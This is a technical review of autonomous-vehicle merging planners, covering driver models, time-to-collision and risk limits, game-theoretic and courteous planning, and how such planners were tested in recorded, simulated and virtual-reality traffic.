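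Some tolerance for predicted collision risk is hard to avoid. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026), a driving system from the University of Georgia, also rejects paths whose predicted risk is too high, but its limit is 30% and applies to all other road users together over the next four seconds. Its predictions were off by 0.5 metres on average over the first two seconds and by 2 metres at four seconds. Near an intersection, the positions predicted for four seconds ahead cover much of the road, so a car that had to avoid all of them could hardly move.

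They also compared predicted risks with simulated outcomes. When the predicted collision risk was 35%, collisions occurred in 24% of cases, so the predictions overestimated the risk. The 0.5 limit in the merging planner needs a similar check before anyone can treat it as a real probability.

Designers could also put safety consciousness into the car's own reward. In the September paper, Li and colleagues note that this reward can be customised, for instance by adding other drivers' progress to reduce congestion from the merge. Suppose the reward is the average of $h$ and progress, and the road ahead is clear, so $h$ is 1 whether the car merges or waits. The merge with a 40% chance of contact now scores 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57, and waiting scores 0.75.

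The car waits even though $h$ is the same for both options, because a collision now forfeits the reward for $h$ as well as the reward for progress. The highest collision risk at which it would merge falls from 44% to 21%. Any fixed bonus for avoiding contact would also lower this limit, and a bonus of 10 would lower it to about 4%.

The car's own $h$ would also discourage it from merging close behind a slower vehicle. A merge that left it with a TTC of 1 second would score at most 0.59, even with no risk of contact, and the car would wait. But the main danger in a forced merge often comes from behind, which the car's own $h$ doesn't measure. Adding the following driver's $h$ would help with a slow merge but not with a tight one at matching speed, where that driver's $h$ is 1.

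A headway term would also penalise the tight merge. The merging planner in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) has separate rules for avoiding collisions, not making the vehicle behind brake, and keeping a three-second headway after merging. For rules that depend on other drivers' uncertain behaviour, it scores a plan by the average of its worst outcomes rather than of all outcomes, so good progress in the most likely futures can't make up for a crash in less likely ones.

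### Predictions that ignore the car's own plan

In the September paper, Li and colleagues say the planner's reward calculation "is not reactive", meaning it doesn't predict how other vehicles will react to what the car does. The planner gives the human driver in the next lane the same chance of braking whether the car is about to merge or plans to stay on the ramp.

Li and colleagues chose this approach to save computing time. A game-theoretic planner could work out how each vehicle would respond to the other, but they consider this too demanding in practice. Because their planner leaves out those responses, it can consider one neighbour at a time, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of neighbours.

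The modelled human takes some account of the car by averaging over everything the car could do, and this average is the same whichever trajectory the car has chosen.

The October method keeps this assumption, because its predictions still depend only on the vehicles' current positions and speeds and on the car's beliefs about the drivers. It differs in how the car chooses what to do and how soon the car can correct itself. The September planner chooses one of five actions for the next one or two seconds, rating each action by averaging over every sequence that could follow it. With three steps, 25 sequences can follow each action, so an action that leads to one excellent sequence can still get a low rating because the other 24 are poor. The October planner compares whole trajectories and follows the best one.

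It also replans every half-second, so the car can respond to a reaction soon after it happens, but can't plan on one in advance.

*Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can't merge into dense traffic because none of the vehicles in its predictions responds to its plan. Suppose a driver has a 60% chance of closing the gap if the car stays on the ramp, but only a 20% chance once the car starts to move over. A planner that used the 60% figure for both cases would reject the merge because it exceeds the 0.5 limit. Such a planner could also accept a merge it should reject, since a competitive driver might speed up when the car starts to move over.

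Konstantinidis and colleagues instead make a separate prediction for each plan the car is considering. They simulate the traffic in steps of 0.2 seconds. The car follows the plan, and a driver model, learned from recorded traffic, controls every other vehicle. Each vehicle responds to where all the others were one step earlier, so a simulated driver can brake because the car has pulled out.

A planner that predicts how other drivers will react to it risks relying on them to get out of the way. The survey *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that cars drive more aggressively when their predictions depend on their own plans. Mustafa and colleagues compared planners that do and don't predict reactions, running each through 20 simulated on-ramp merges with the same prediction network and the same method of choosing a path. The planner that ignored reactions took 11.5 seconds on average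 and crashed in 10% of runs. Three simpler planners that predicted reactions took 7.5 to 9.1 seconds but crashed in 15% to 25% of runs. The team's own planner, which also probes how other drivers will react, took 8.3 seconds and had no crashes.

The planner that ignores reactions crashed in two of its 20 runs, compared with three to five out of 20 for the others. These are too few crashes to show that ignoring reactions is safer. The difference in time is clearer, and it fits the idea that planners that ignore reactions overestimate the danger of merging.

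If so, a limit of 0.5 may partly make up for the failure of Li and colleagues' planner to account for how other drivers react to the car. With a much stricter limit, the car would reject most merges that depend on someone making room. But the higher limit is justified only for drivers who respond to the car. A driver who hasn't noticed the car won't brake any sooner when it starts to merge, so for that driver a predicted 40% chance of a collision may not be too high.

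## How do other planners use driver models and time-to-collision?

Li and colleagues' planner uses TTC only to predict other drivers, and its predictions stay the same whatever the car plans to do. Other planners differ in one or both respects. Some predict how a driver will respond to what the car does, and choose a plan partly for that response. Others include TTC in the car's reward, so the car avoids leaving other drivers a short TTC even if it expects them to brake.

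### Planning for the driver's response

Most early planners predicted where other drivers would go and then kept out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, argued that this makes a car defensive and hard for other people to read. Their planner instead treats the human as someone who picks the best response to whatever the car does. If $x$ is the current traffic situation, $u_R$ is the car's plan and $R_H$ is the human's reward, the predicted response is

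$$u_H^*(x, u_R) = \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x, u_R, u_H)$$

and the car chooses the plan that maximises its own reward, $R_R$, given that response:

$$\max_{u_R} R_R\bigl(x, u_R, u_H^*(x, u_R)\bigr)$$

The weights in the human's reward come from inverse reinforcement learning on people's driving in a simulator. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* lists distances to lane boundaries and other cars as examples of possible features, but not TTC.

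Suppose the car scores 0.9 for merging ahead of a human, 0.5 for merging behind and −10 for a crash. The human scores 1 for holding speed safely, 0.5 for braking and −10 for a crash. Once the car has pulled out, the human's best response is to brake, so the planner predicts braking and merges ahead. A planner that treated the human as a moving obstacle would expect them to hold their speed, so it would merge behind. Sadigh and colleagues illustrate their method with the same contrast.

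The car also influenced drivers in less obvious ways. It blocked two lanes to get a driver to move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get a driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals. A user study suggested that the car could get drivers to respond as planned, and Sadigh later described the resulting driving as more assertive, more efficient and often safer.

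The method's weakness is that it predicts only the human driver's best response, so it ignores the possibility that the driver hasn't noticed the autonomous car. In the example, merging ahead is worthwhile only if the chance that the human fails to brake is below 3.7%, but the planner assumes that chance is zero.

*Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) applies a similar idea to a driver model built from a desired headway and a desired speed. An autonomous car that just drives along learns little about a human stuck behind it, because it will estimate the human's desired speed to be no higher than its own speed. The car therefore probes for the human's desired speed. If that speed is above a cutoff, such as 23 m/s, the car heads for the widest gap in the inner lane and slows down to block the human, who then changes lanes. Blocking works in this model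 partly because the human wants to keep a certain headway.

### Leaders and followers

The 2021 merging planner by Liu and colleagues also predicts responses, but it allows for two kinds of driver. A "follower" assumes that the other vehicle might do anything, and picks the trajectory whose worst possible outcome is best. A "leader" assumes that the other vehicle is a follower, and picks the trajectory that is best under that assumption.

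With the human's scores from the previous example, a follower brakes because holding speed could end in a crash, which scores −10, while braking scores 0.5 at worst. A leader expects the car on the ramp to wait, so holding speed scores 1. Two drivers with the same reward can act differently because they expect different things of the other vehicle. Li and colleagues' model would explain the same difference by the drivers' weights or social value orientation.

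The planner chooses from 162 trajectories for the car, including some in which the car starts a lane change and then abandons it. It predicts which of 81 trajectories each highway vehicle will choose. Solving the game repeatedly takes too long for a moving car, so Liu and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the leader and the follower.

To keep the car safe, they limit the total predicted risk:

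$$\sum_{k} P(\text{plan becomes unsafe with vehicle } k) \le 0.1$$

The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The limit therefore keeps the total predicted risk at or below 10% for all the vehicles considered over the whole plan. Li and colleagues' later limit of 50% applies separately to each neighbour and each half-second segment, so it is much looser.

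The 10% limit also determines how much evidence the car needs before it can plan to merge ahead. Each role has one predicted trajectory, so when merging ahead is safe only if the other driver is a follower, the risk equals the probability that the driver is a leader. That probability starts at 50% and must fall to 10%. Two observations that are each three times as likely from a follower would be just enough.

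Liu and colleagues tested the planner on 198 merges recorded on US Highway 101 during a morning rush hour. The planner replaced the merging driver, while every other vehicle repeated its recorded movements. The car merged successfully 193 times, ran out of lane four times and collided once. They attribute the failures mainly to dense traffic and to uncertainty about the other drivers' intentions.

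The result is hard to interpret because the recorded vehicles couldn't react to the car. They couldn't brake for it, even when their drivers would have. But some drivers had probably made room for the original human driver, and the car could use that space without negotiating for it.

### Persuading a driver to give way

Liu and colleagues assumed that a driver keeps the same role throughout a merge. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) lets the role change. Its modelled human watches the car and estimates whether it is a leader or a follower. A human who starts as a leader may switch to yielding after deciding that the car is also a leader, so the car can plan to look like a leader.

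The car plans five seconds ahead. Its plan allows for either role at the start and either role after the human has seen the first part of the plan, which gives four possible futures. The planner rejects any plan with more than a 2% predicted chance that the two vehicles will come within 7.5 metres (1.5 car lengths) of each other.

He and colleagues simulated an intersection where an autonomous car and a human driver both approach at about 4 m/s from about 20 metres away, and the first to reach the line has priority. When the autonomous car used the older leader–follower model and the human started as a leader, the human went first in all 1,000 runs. With the persuasive planner, the autonomous car went first in 87.8% of runs.

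The result depends on how willing the human is to switch and on how willing the car assumes they are. The table shows runs in which the human started as a leader.

| Human's actual chance of switching | Chance the car assumes | Runs in which the car goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 100% | 78.1% |
| 100% | 98% | 78.9% |
| 100% | 95% | 0% |

The sudden drop in the last row comes from the 2% limit. A car that assumes a 95% chance of switching has to allow for a 5% chance that the human will keep going, so the planner rejects any plan that needs the human to yield.

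Overestimating the human's willingness hurts the car's performance much less. A human with a 30% chance of switching at each step would have an 83% chance of switching within five steps, which may explain why persuasion still usually worked in the second row. None of the simulations produced a collision or broke the distance limit, even when the car's assumption was badly wrong.

This planner would be difficult to use on a real road, because nobody can measure a stranger's willingness to yield to within three percentage points. A realistic estimate would usually rule out persuasion, and an optimistic one would make the 2% limit mean little. All the humans in these tests were simulated, and He and colleagues list tests with real people as future work.

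### Time-to-collision in the car's own reward

All these planners depend on accurate predictions. *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues, 2023) includes TTC in the car's reward because its predictions were wrong in at least one case.

Their driver model extends the Intelligent Driver Model with two numbers that represent how much attention a driver pays to the vehicle ahead and to the car on the ramp. A neural network estimates these numbers, along with the driver's desired speed, headway and braking, from the vehicle's motion so far. The planner then simulates sequences of manoeuvres, such as merging, giving way or following more closely, and scores them as follows.

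| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| The car completes the merge | +5 |
| The merge is still incomplete after a decision | −0.3 |
| Another vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² or harder | −5 |
| The vehicle behind has a TTC below 3.3 s or a headway below 1.3 s | −10 |

The network had learned only from driving without collisions, so it predicted badly when vehicles came very close. A manoeuvre could therefore look reasonable in the planner's simulation but be catastrophic when the car carried it out. The last penalty keeps the car away from situations the driver model can't predict. This simple fix would suit any model trained on ordinary traffic.

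The penalty covers both the slow merge and the merge 9 metres ahead at matching speed, but a penalty on TTC alone would miss the second. For a human driving at 30 m/s, the headway limit requires a gap of 39 metres. The TTC limit requires a larger gap only if the human is closing at over 11.8 m/s.

These weights make the car much more cautious than Li and colleagues' planner. Suppose the car can merge now, with a probability $p$ of incurring the 10-point penalty once, or merge safely one decision later. With Arbabi and colleagues' discount factor of 0.9, merging now scores $5 - 10p$ and waiting scores $-0.3 + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.2$, so the car waits if $p$ is above 8%. In the earlier one-step example, Li and colleagues' car would merge unless the chance of contact exceeded 44%.

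The thresholds have a weaker basis. Arbabi and colleagues set them at the values that 10% of merging vehicles fell below in a dataset from a traffic simulator. A TTC below 3.3 seconds is therefore unusual among simulated drivers, but this doesn't show how dangerous it is for real ones.

In 100 simulated traffic scenes, the planner reached zero safety violations. A version that assumed every driver had a "normal" style took more risks, and its average reward fell when it had more time to plan, probably because it planned more thoroughly around a false assumption. A planner that followed a simple rule, merging only when TTC was above 5.6 seconds and headway was above 2.5 seconds, was also safe but took the longest to merge. The full planner took too long to make decisions. It simulated 150 sequences for each decision at about 0.2 seconds per sequence, so it needed about 30 seconds to make a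 choice that a car has to make about once a second.

*Z-Merge* penalises a short TTC with the vehicle ahead instead of the one behind. Its 1.2-second threshold comes from a 2001 study of the headways that highway drivers prefer, so it confuses headway with TTC, as Li and colleagues' 3-second cap does.

A more serious flaw is that the rest of its safety reward, as printed, penalises a close gap more than a collision. A collision scores −1, while being within 12 metres of the vehicles ahead or behind in the target lane scores −12 divided by the distance in metres, which is −2 at 6 metres. *Z-Merge* then compresses each score to lie between −1 and 1, but the 6-metre gap still scores worse, at −0.96 against −0.76 for the collision. This reward would fail the kind of sanity check that Knox and colleagues proposed.

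In simulations where 60% of the vehicles used *Z-Merge*, 93% of the vehicles on the ramp merged successfully and 2.7% of the autonomous vehicles collided. A rival method that only adjusted the gaps between vehicles had a collision rate below 0.1%, but only 59% of its merges succeeded and traffic moved at less than half the speed it did with *Z-Merge*. A TTC penalty evidently does not guarantee safety when the car's reward also includes speed, queues and comfort.

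A threshold treats every TTC above it as equally good. The intersection planner in *Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making Framework for Considering Malicious Behavior at Unsignalized Intersections* avoids this with a safety score of

$$1 - e^{-k(\text{TTC} - \text{TTC}_{\min})}$$

when the car is moving above a set speed. Each extra second of TTC adds less than the one before, but no second is worthless. This fits what TTC measures better than either a straight line or a sudden step, although the designer still has to choose $k$.

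### Do these planners take advantage of cautious drivers?

A planner that predicts which drivers will brake can gain by pulling out in front of them. Drivers who care more about keeping a long TTC make room more reliably, so cars with such a planner will cut in on them more often. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warned that autonomous cars were starting to become more aggressive as researchers adopted game-theoretic planning.

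Several planners behave as the objection predicts. The car in *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* speeds up on the ramp to test the drivers beside it. In one simulation, an aggressive driver responded by accelerating, so the car dropped back and merged ahead of a more cautious driver further behind. When the aggressive driver became cautious, the car merged in front of them instead. When every driver was aggressive, the car kept slowing down until it could merge.

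The planner by Liu and colleagues can also misclassify a cautious driver as one who will yield. In one test, three simulated drivers were only following the vehicle ahead, not yielding. When they kept headways of 0.5 seconds, the car waited for all three to pass. When they kept headways of 1.5 seconds, the planner estimated that the second driver was probably a follower, and the car merged in front of that driver.

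However, the longer gap is also safer. At 30 m/s, a headway of 1.5 seconds is 45 metres and one of 0.5 seconds is 15 metres, and nobody would want the car to choose the shorter gap. In a forced merge, someone usually has to make room, and human drivers also merge in front of whoever leaves a gap. The objection is stronger when the car has an alternative that is nearly as good for it, or when it creates the danger that makes the other driver yield, like the car that brakes to block a human.

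Testing main-road drivers before merging may even benefit them. The evolutionary planner had no collisions in 100 simulated merges. The main-road vehicle chosen to measure the effect on traffic had a final speed of 9.1 m/s, compared with 7.9 to 8.8 m/s under three other game-theoretic planners. The main-road drivers' average TTC was 6.2 seconds, compared with 4.5 to 5.9. But average TTC can be high even if TTC briefly falls dangerously low, and these figures don't show whether the cautious drivers did a disproportionate amount of the braking.

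People could take advantage of a car that always gave way. Arbabi and colleagues cite research suggesting that some drivers may become combative towards autonomous cars because they expect the cars to put safety first. They simulated a driver who began normally and then accelerated to close the gap. The autonomous car abandoned the merge, braked rapidly towards the end of the ramp and let the driver pass. This was the safe response, but a driver who learned that accelerating always worked would have little reason to let such cars in.

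People may want autonomous vehicles to be less selfish than a reward for progress alone would make them. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of Germans to choose manoeuvres for autonomous vehicles in everyday traffic. Participants were willing to accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users. A car that makes another driver brake hard to save its passengers a short wait instead puts others at risk for its passengers' benefit.

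### Courtesy and limits on braking

One response is to add courtesy to the car's reward. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* formalizes this in a way that allows for irrational human behavior, and reports that courtesy also helps explain how people drive in recorded highway traffic. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that predictions got worse without a weight on inconvenience to others.

A simple courtesy term would subtract some multiple $k$ of the reward that the other driver loses because of the car:

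$$R_{\text{courteous}} = R_{\text{car}} - k\,\bigl(R_{\text{human, car waits}} - R_{\text{human, car merges}}\bigr)$$

If merging raises the car's reward from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the human's from 1 to 0.5, the car merges only if $k$ is below 0.8. With $k = 1$, it gives the human's reward the same weight as its own, so it waits.

The courtesy term works only if the human's reward includes the ways the merge harms them. Suppose Li and colleagues' filter has identified a driver as caring only about safety consciousness. If the car merges 9 metres ahead at matching speed, $h$ stays at 1, so the driver appears to lose nothing and the term is zero. Even in the slow merge, $h$ recovers once the driver brakes, and the braking itself doesn't count because this driver supposedly doesn't mind it. The most cautious drivers would then get the least courtesy. A designer could avoid this by calculating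 courtesy with the same penalties for every driver, including penalties for short headway and braking, whatever weights the filter has inferred.

A planner can directly penalise the braking that its car imposes on others. Arbabi and colleagues' 5-point penalty applies when any other vehicle in the scene brakes at 4 m/s² or harder, so it can also apply when the car cuts in on one driver and another driver further back has to brake. Their simple merging rule caused hard braking in almost half of the simulated scenes when they gave it low TTC and headway thresholds.

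The penalty still depends on the driver model. The slow merge incurs no penalty if the human reacts at once, but a one-second delay raises the braking needed to 5 m/s², which does. A planner that assumes instant reactions would miss this penalty. The penalty is also all or nothing, so the car could make a cautious driver brake at 3.9 m/s² every time without losing any reward. If the penalty grew with the braking, the car would lose reward in this case too.

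A limit on collision risk can't replace either of these. If a cautious driver brakes hard enough to avoid a crash, the predicted chance of a collision is low, so the plan passes whether the limit is 2% or 50%.

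## How accurate are the driver models, and how safe were the plans in tests?

A plan that relies on a driver to brake can be unsafe if the model wrongly predicts that they will. Researchers can test the predictions by comparing them with recordings of real drivers, and test the whole planner by letting it merge into traffic.

### Prediction errors in metres

Li and colleagues tested their October driver model on 6,774 trajectories from High-D, a dataset of drone recordings of German highways. The filter estimated the driver's orientation and weights from the first 1 to 18 seconds of each trajectory, and the model then predicted the next 1 to 9 seconds. The error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, averaged over the length of the prediction and over all the possible trajectories the model generated, weighted by probability.

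The mean error was below 4 metres for all these prediction lengths. For predictions of up to 6 seconds, the standard deviation was below 1.5 metres and the largest error was below 5 metres in most cases. The errors varied more for predictions of 7 to 9 seconds. Observing a driver for longer reduced both the spread and the largest errors. Li and colleagues chose a six-second planning horizon partly because of these results.

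The average error over a whole prediction understates the error at the end, when a planned merge may be finishing. If the model gets a driver's acceleration wrong by a constant amount, the position error grows with the square of time, and the final error is three times the average. An average error of 3 metres over six seconds would then mean a final error of 9 metres, which is the length of the entire gap in the merge at matching speed.

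Averaging over trajectories can hide a worse fault, because the model could predict a crash one time in eight and still have an error below 4 metres. In the slow merge, it gave an ordinary driver a 13% chance of driving through the car ahead. If the driver actually brakes and the model's other 87% is exactly right, the error would be 13% of the distance between a driver who brakes and one who keeps going. That distance averages 21 metres over six seconds, so the error would be 2.7 metres.

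Li and colleagues also don't report a baseline, such as the constant-speed prediction that Huang and colleagues compared with their learned rewards. Most highway drivers hold a nearly constant speed for several seconds, so this prediction might work almost as well as Li and colleagues' model. If a driver sped up at 0.3 m/s², it would be wrong by only 1.8 metres on average over six seconds.

### Predicting the right manoeuvre

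A model can also predict the wrong manoeuvre with only a small distance error. Lanes in High-D are 3.5 metres wide, so a model that puts a car in the wrong lane may be only 3.5 metres off. In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) therefore recommend testing a driver model in two stages before using it in a planner. The first stage checks whether the model chooses the same manoeuvre as a real driver, such as a lane change. The second checks whether it carries out the manoeuvre with similar safety margins, including TTC and headway.

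They tried this on the driver model from Sadigh and colleagues' planner, which they rebuilt from a 2018 version of that work. The modelled driver gets rewards for travelling at a preferred speed, keeping to the centre of a lane, staying on the road and keeping its distance from other vehicles.

Siebinga and colleagues extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left from High-D and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a separate set of weights from each one. The method failed for 2,302 of them. The researchers put each of the 3,279 resulting driver models back into the situation it was fitted to, where the human driver had changed lanes safely, and gave it the exact future movements of the surrounding vehicles.

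| What the modelled driver did | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes, as the human had | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Hit another vehicle | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed in lane | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

The model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases, although its training data contained no examples of either. If we also count failed training attempts, it reproduced only 24% of the original lane changes.

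When the modelled drivers did change lanes, they left smaller safety margins than the human drivers. Their average inverse TTC was 0.47 per second (a TTC of about 2.1 seconds), compared with 0.19 for the humans (about 5.3 seconds). Their average headway was 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 for the humans.

Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the crashes to the reward's distance term, which penalizes closeness to other vehicles. In one recording, a driver moved into a lane where other vehicles were close. The model could fit this move only by learning a low weight on avoiding collisions. With that weight, the modelled driver stayed in the original lane and hit the vehicle ahead.

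They suggest replacing the distance term with one based on TTC. Li and colleagues' model already has a TTC term, but they report only distance errors, so we don't know whether it would pass the two-stage test. The failure rate may not apply to Li and colleagues' model, because Sadigh and colleagues' modelled driver planned only 0.2 seconds ahead in this test, or about 6 metres at the average speed. A driver who looks six seconds ahead has more reason to overtake a slow truck and more time to avoid hitting it.

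### Merging into recorded traffic

In the simulated merge described earlier, Li and colleagues' car took a gap that the older leader–follower planner missed. Li and colleagues conclude from this that their method can merge faster "in certain cases", but the test was a single scenario with five vehicles, so it doesn't show how often such cases arise.

Like Liu and colleagues' test of the leader–follower planner, the September and October papers use log replay, in which the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Only 3 of the 60 High-D recordings include a ramp, and those 3 contain 75 merging vehicles, all filmed at one location between 9:15 and 9:53 on a Wednesday morning in July 2018. In each test, the planner's car replaced one merging vehicle, starting at its recorded position and speed. A test counted as a failure if the car collided or was still on the ramp at the end.

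Each version of the planner succeeded in all 75 merges. The October version merged faster than the human drivers had, and finished within five seconds in 64 cases. A lane change takes four seconds in its model, so the car usually began to move over within about a second. This suggests that most of the gaps were there from the start and the car rarely had to negotiate for one.

Log replay can show that a planner can navigate highway traffic with real positions and speeds. But the car may use space that drivers had made for someone else, as it could in Liu and colleagues' test. In one example, a driver changed lanes to let the original vehicle in, and the autonomous car took the gap. The recorded drivers also couldn't react to the car by speeding up to keep it out, or by braking so hard that they endangered someone behind.

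The planner with the perfect score isn't necessarily better than the leader–follower planner, which succeeded in 193 of 198 merges on US Highway 101. A planner with that success rate would have a 15% chance of completing 75 merges without a failure. The Highway 101 traffic was also recorded during a congested rush hour.

### Merging into simulated traffic

The October tests, run in the Carla simulator, used vehicles that react to the traffic around them. By default, Carla's drivers are unlikely to yield to a car on a ramp, so Li and colleagues gave each driver near the ramp some probability of yielding. A yielding driver follows the car on the ramp as if it were the vehicle ahead, using a rule derived from the Intelligent Driver Model. The team ran 50 merges at each of four yielding probabilities, starting at zero.

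All 200 merges succeeded, most of them in less than 9 seconds. Merging took longer in dense traffic and less time when more drivers yielded. In one dense line of vehicles, the car tried to enter a gap, abandoned the attempt after 4.6 seconds, and then merged into the next gap back when that gap widened.

The 50 merges in which nobody yielded are the most informative, because they show that the car didn't need other drivers to make room. The other 150 show that it could also merge when drivers didn't follow Li and colleagues' driver model. But the tests didn't include the drivers most likely to make a reasonable plan fail, those who look away, react late or deliberately close the gap.

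### What a perfect score rules out

A run of successes limits how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. If a planner fails with probability $p$ in each merge, its chance of succeeding in $n$ independent merges is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The upper bound on the failure rate is 3.9% (one in 26 merges) for the 75 merges in High-D and 1.5% (one in 67) for the 200 in Carla. A driver who failed that often would be dangerous. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 merges without a failure.

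Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume the merges are independent and typical of the traffic the car will meet. Merges on the same ramp within 38 minutes have the same road, weather and traffic, so they provide less evidence than 75 merges chosen at random from many highways.

A merge counted as a success could still have come close to a crash. In both sets of tests, Li and colleagues report whether the car merged and how long it took, but not the lowest TTC, the headway left for the driver behind, or how hard anyone had to brake. By their definition, the car succeeds if it merges 9 metres ahead of a human at 30 m/s, or if it pulls out at 20 m/s and forces the human to brake hard. Their driver model includes TTC and they had every vehicle's position and speed, so they could have calculated these margins for each merge.

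### A harder test

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding way to test an autonomous vehicle. (This is not the Liu team that designed the leader–follower planner.) In *Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues apply the method to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They did most of the testing in a simulation of Mcity, a University of Michigan test facility with city streets, traffic lights and roundabouts. The results don't show how Li and colleagues' planner would perform, but they illustrate what a harder test can reveal.

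In one part of the assessment, the car makes complete trips through simulated traffic. The simulated drivers follow a model of human driving and respond to the car and to each other. Each driver also has a small chance of mistakenly overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. With only these drivers on the road, there were 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash records.

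At that rate, a tester would have to wait a very long time for a crash. The simulation therefore finds moments when a crash is possible, picks the vehicle most likely to cause it and makes that vehicle's dangerous actions more common. To keep the estimated crash rate unbiased, each trip $x$ then gets a weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of } x \text{ in normal traffic}}{\text{probability of } x \text{ in the test}}$$

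Suppose a driver would overlook the car once in 10,000 encounters in normal traffic, but does so once in 10 in the test. Each resulting crash then counts as one-thousandth of a crash.

After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so faulty sensors can't explain the crashes. Official records omit some minor human crashes, but underreporting is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

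Some of the problems came from how Autoware predicted other drivers' movements. When it had the right of way in a roundabout, it didn't respond to an aggressive driver until that driver had entered its path, which caused several crashes. At an intersection, it stopped and blocked traffic because it predicted that a driver approaching a red light would continue at the same speed.

### Grading caution

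The other part of the assessment resembles a driving exam and covers 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in or merging into a roundabout. Liu, Wang and colleagues generated 783 cases of varying difficulty, excluding trivial or impossible ones, and ran each three times. A single collision meant failing that skill. The other vehicles in this part follow a script. In the cut-in test, for example, the other driver holds a constant speed once the lane change begins, whatever the tested car does.

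The exam also grades how cautious the car was when it avoided a collision. One of the measures is a normalised minimum TTC, which compares the lowest TTC in the encounter with two reference values. $T_0$ is the lowest TTC that would have occurred if the car had started a standard braking manoeuvre at once, and $T_{1.5}$ is the lowest TTC if it had started 1.5 seconds later, a typical human delay:

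$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln T_0 - \ln \text{TTC}_{\min}}{\ln T_0 - \ln T_{1.5}}$$

A score from 0 to 1 is normal, 1.5 or more is aggressive, and below −0.5 is ultra-conservative. The table compares the grades with $h$ from Li and colleagues' driver model, assuming $T_0$ is 3 seconds and $T_{1.5}$ is 1.5 seconds.

| Lowest TTC | Score | Grade | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | −0.74 | Ultra-conservative | 1 |
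| 2 s | 0.58 | Normal | 0.64 |
| 1 s | 1.58 | Aggressive | 0.29 |

The score changes by the same amount each time TTC halves, so it changes faster as a collision gets closer, while $h$ changes at a constant rate. The reference values also depend on each case's starting speed and distance, so the same TTC can be normal in one encounter and aggressive in another. For steady following, the exam score is based on headway instead, because TTC is often infinite, and a headway of 0.9 to 2.2 seconds is considered normal.

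Liu, Wang and colleagues explain that too much caution is a fault because it slows traffic, and a car that brakes earlier or harder than other drivers expect may be hit from behind.

Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. It followed other vehicles without a collision, but kept a headway of at least 5.5 seconds. It also passed the cut-in test, where its normalised minimum TTC was ultra-conservative in 98 of 108 runs. It braked at about 2 m/s² in almost every run, although the braking required ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 m/s². It therefore braked far too hard in the easy cases and too gently in the hardest one, where it avoided a collision but left only a narrow gap.

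In the roundabout merge, the closest of the 14 skills to a highway merge, Autoware collided in 8 of 120 runs and was too cautious on the approach in 94 others. Increasing every safety margin to reduce collisions would make the overcautious runs worse and might not prevent the collisions. In the test with an oncoming car in its lane, for instance, Autoware crashed in 71% of runs because it never steered out of the way, and extra following distance would not have fixed that.

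### Merging with live drivers

Li and colleagues tested their planner only with recorded and simulated drivers. Live drivers can react in ways that no model includes, and they can say how the encounter felt. Some early tests with people were small and unrealistic. In Sadigh and colleagues' study, for example, there were eight participants, who saw the road from above. Siebinga and colleagues point out that this view removes looming, the visual cue that lets drivers judge TTC.

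In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) tested 20 people in pairs in a virtual-reality simulator. Each participant merged or drove on the highway, sometimes with the other participant and sometimes with an automated car that used Sadigh and colleagues' planner. The participants thought they were always interacting with each other.

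In 200 trials per condition, participants on the highway had 2 collisions with human drivers and 5 with the automated car. Participants on the ramp had 1 collision with human drivers and 6 with the automated car. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were too few collisions to tell whether the automated car was as safe as human drivers or more dangerous.

The reactions of the participants were clearer. Participants spent significantly more time looking at the automated car than at human-driven ones, and felt safe less often by the end of the merge. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, though nobody had told them that two of the colours marked automated cars. Several found the automated cars unpredictable or aggressive, and one wrote that a car "didn't know what he wanted to do".

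These results call for caution because the simulator had no mirrors, most participants were students or researchers at one university, and Scarì and colleagues had to retune the planner's weights for their simulator. A better-tuned planner might have seemed more natural.

*CommonRoad-Game* (2026) presents software that makes such tests easier to run by letting a person drive in the same simulation as a planner. It demonstrates the software with two planners, one of them based on the Intelligent Driver Model. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (2026) analyses how people in a virtual-reality simulator respond to three kinds of automated car at an intersection. One kind yields, one doesn't, and the third decides by imitating recorded human drivers.

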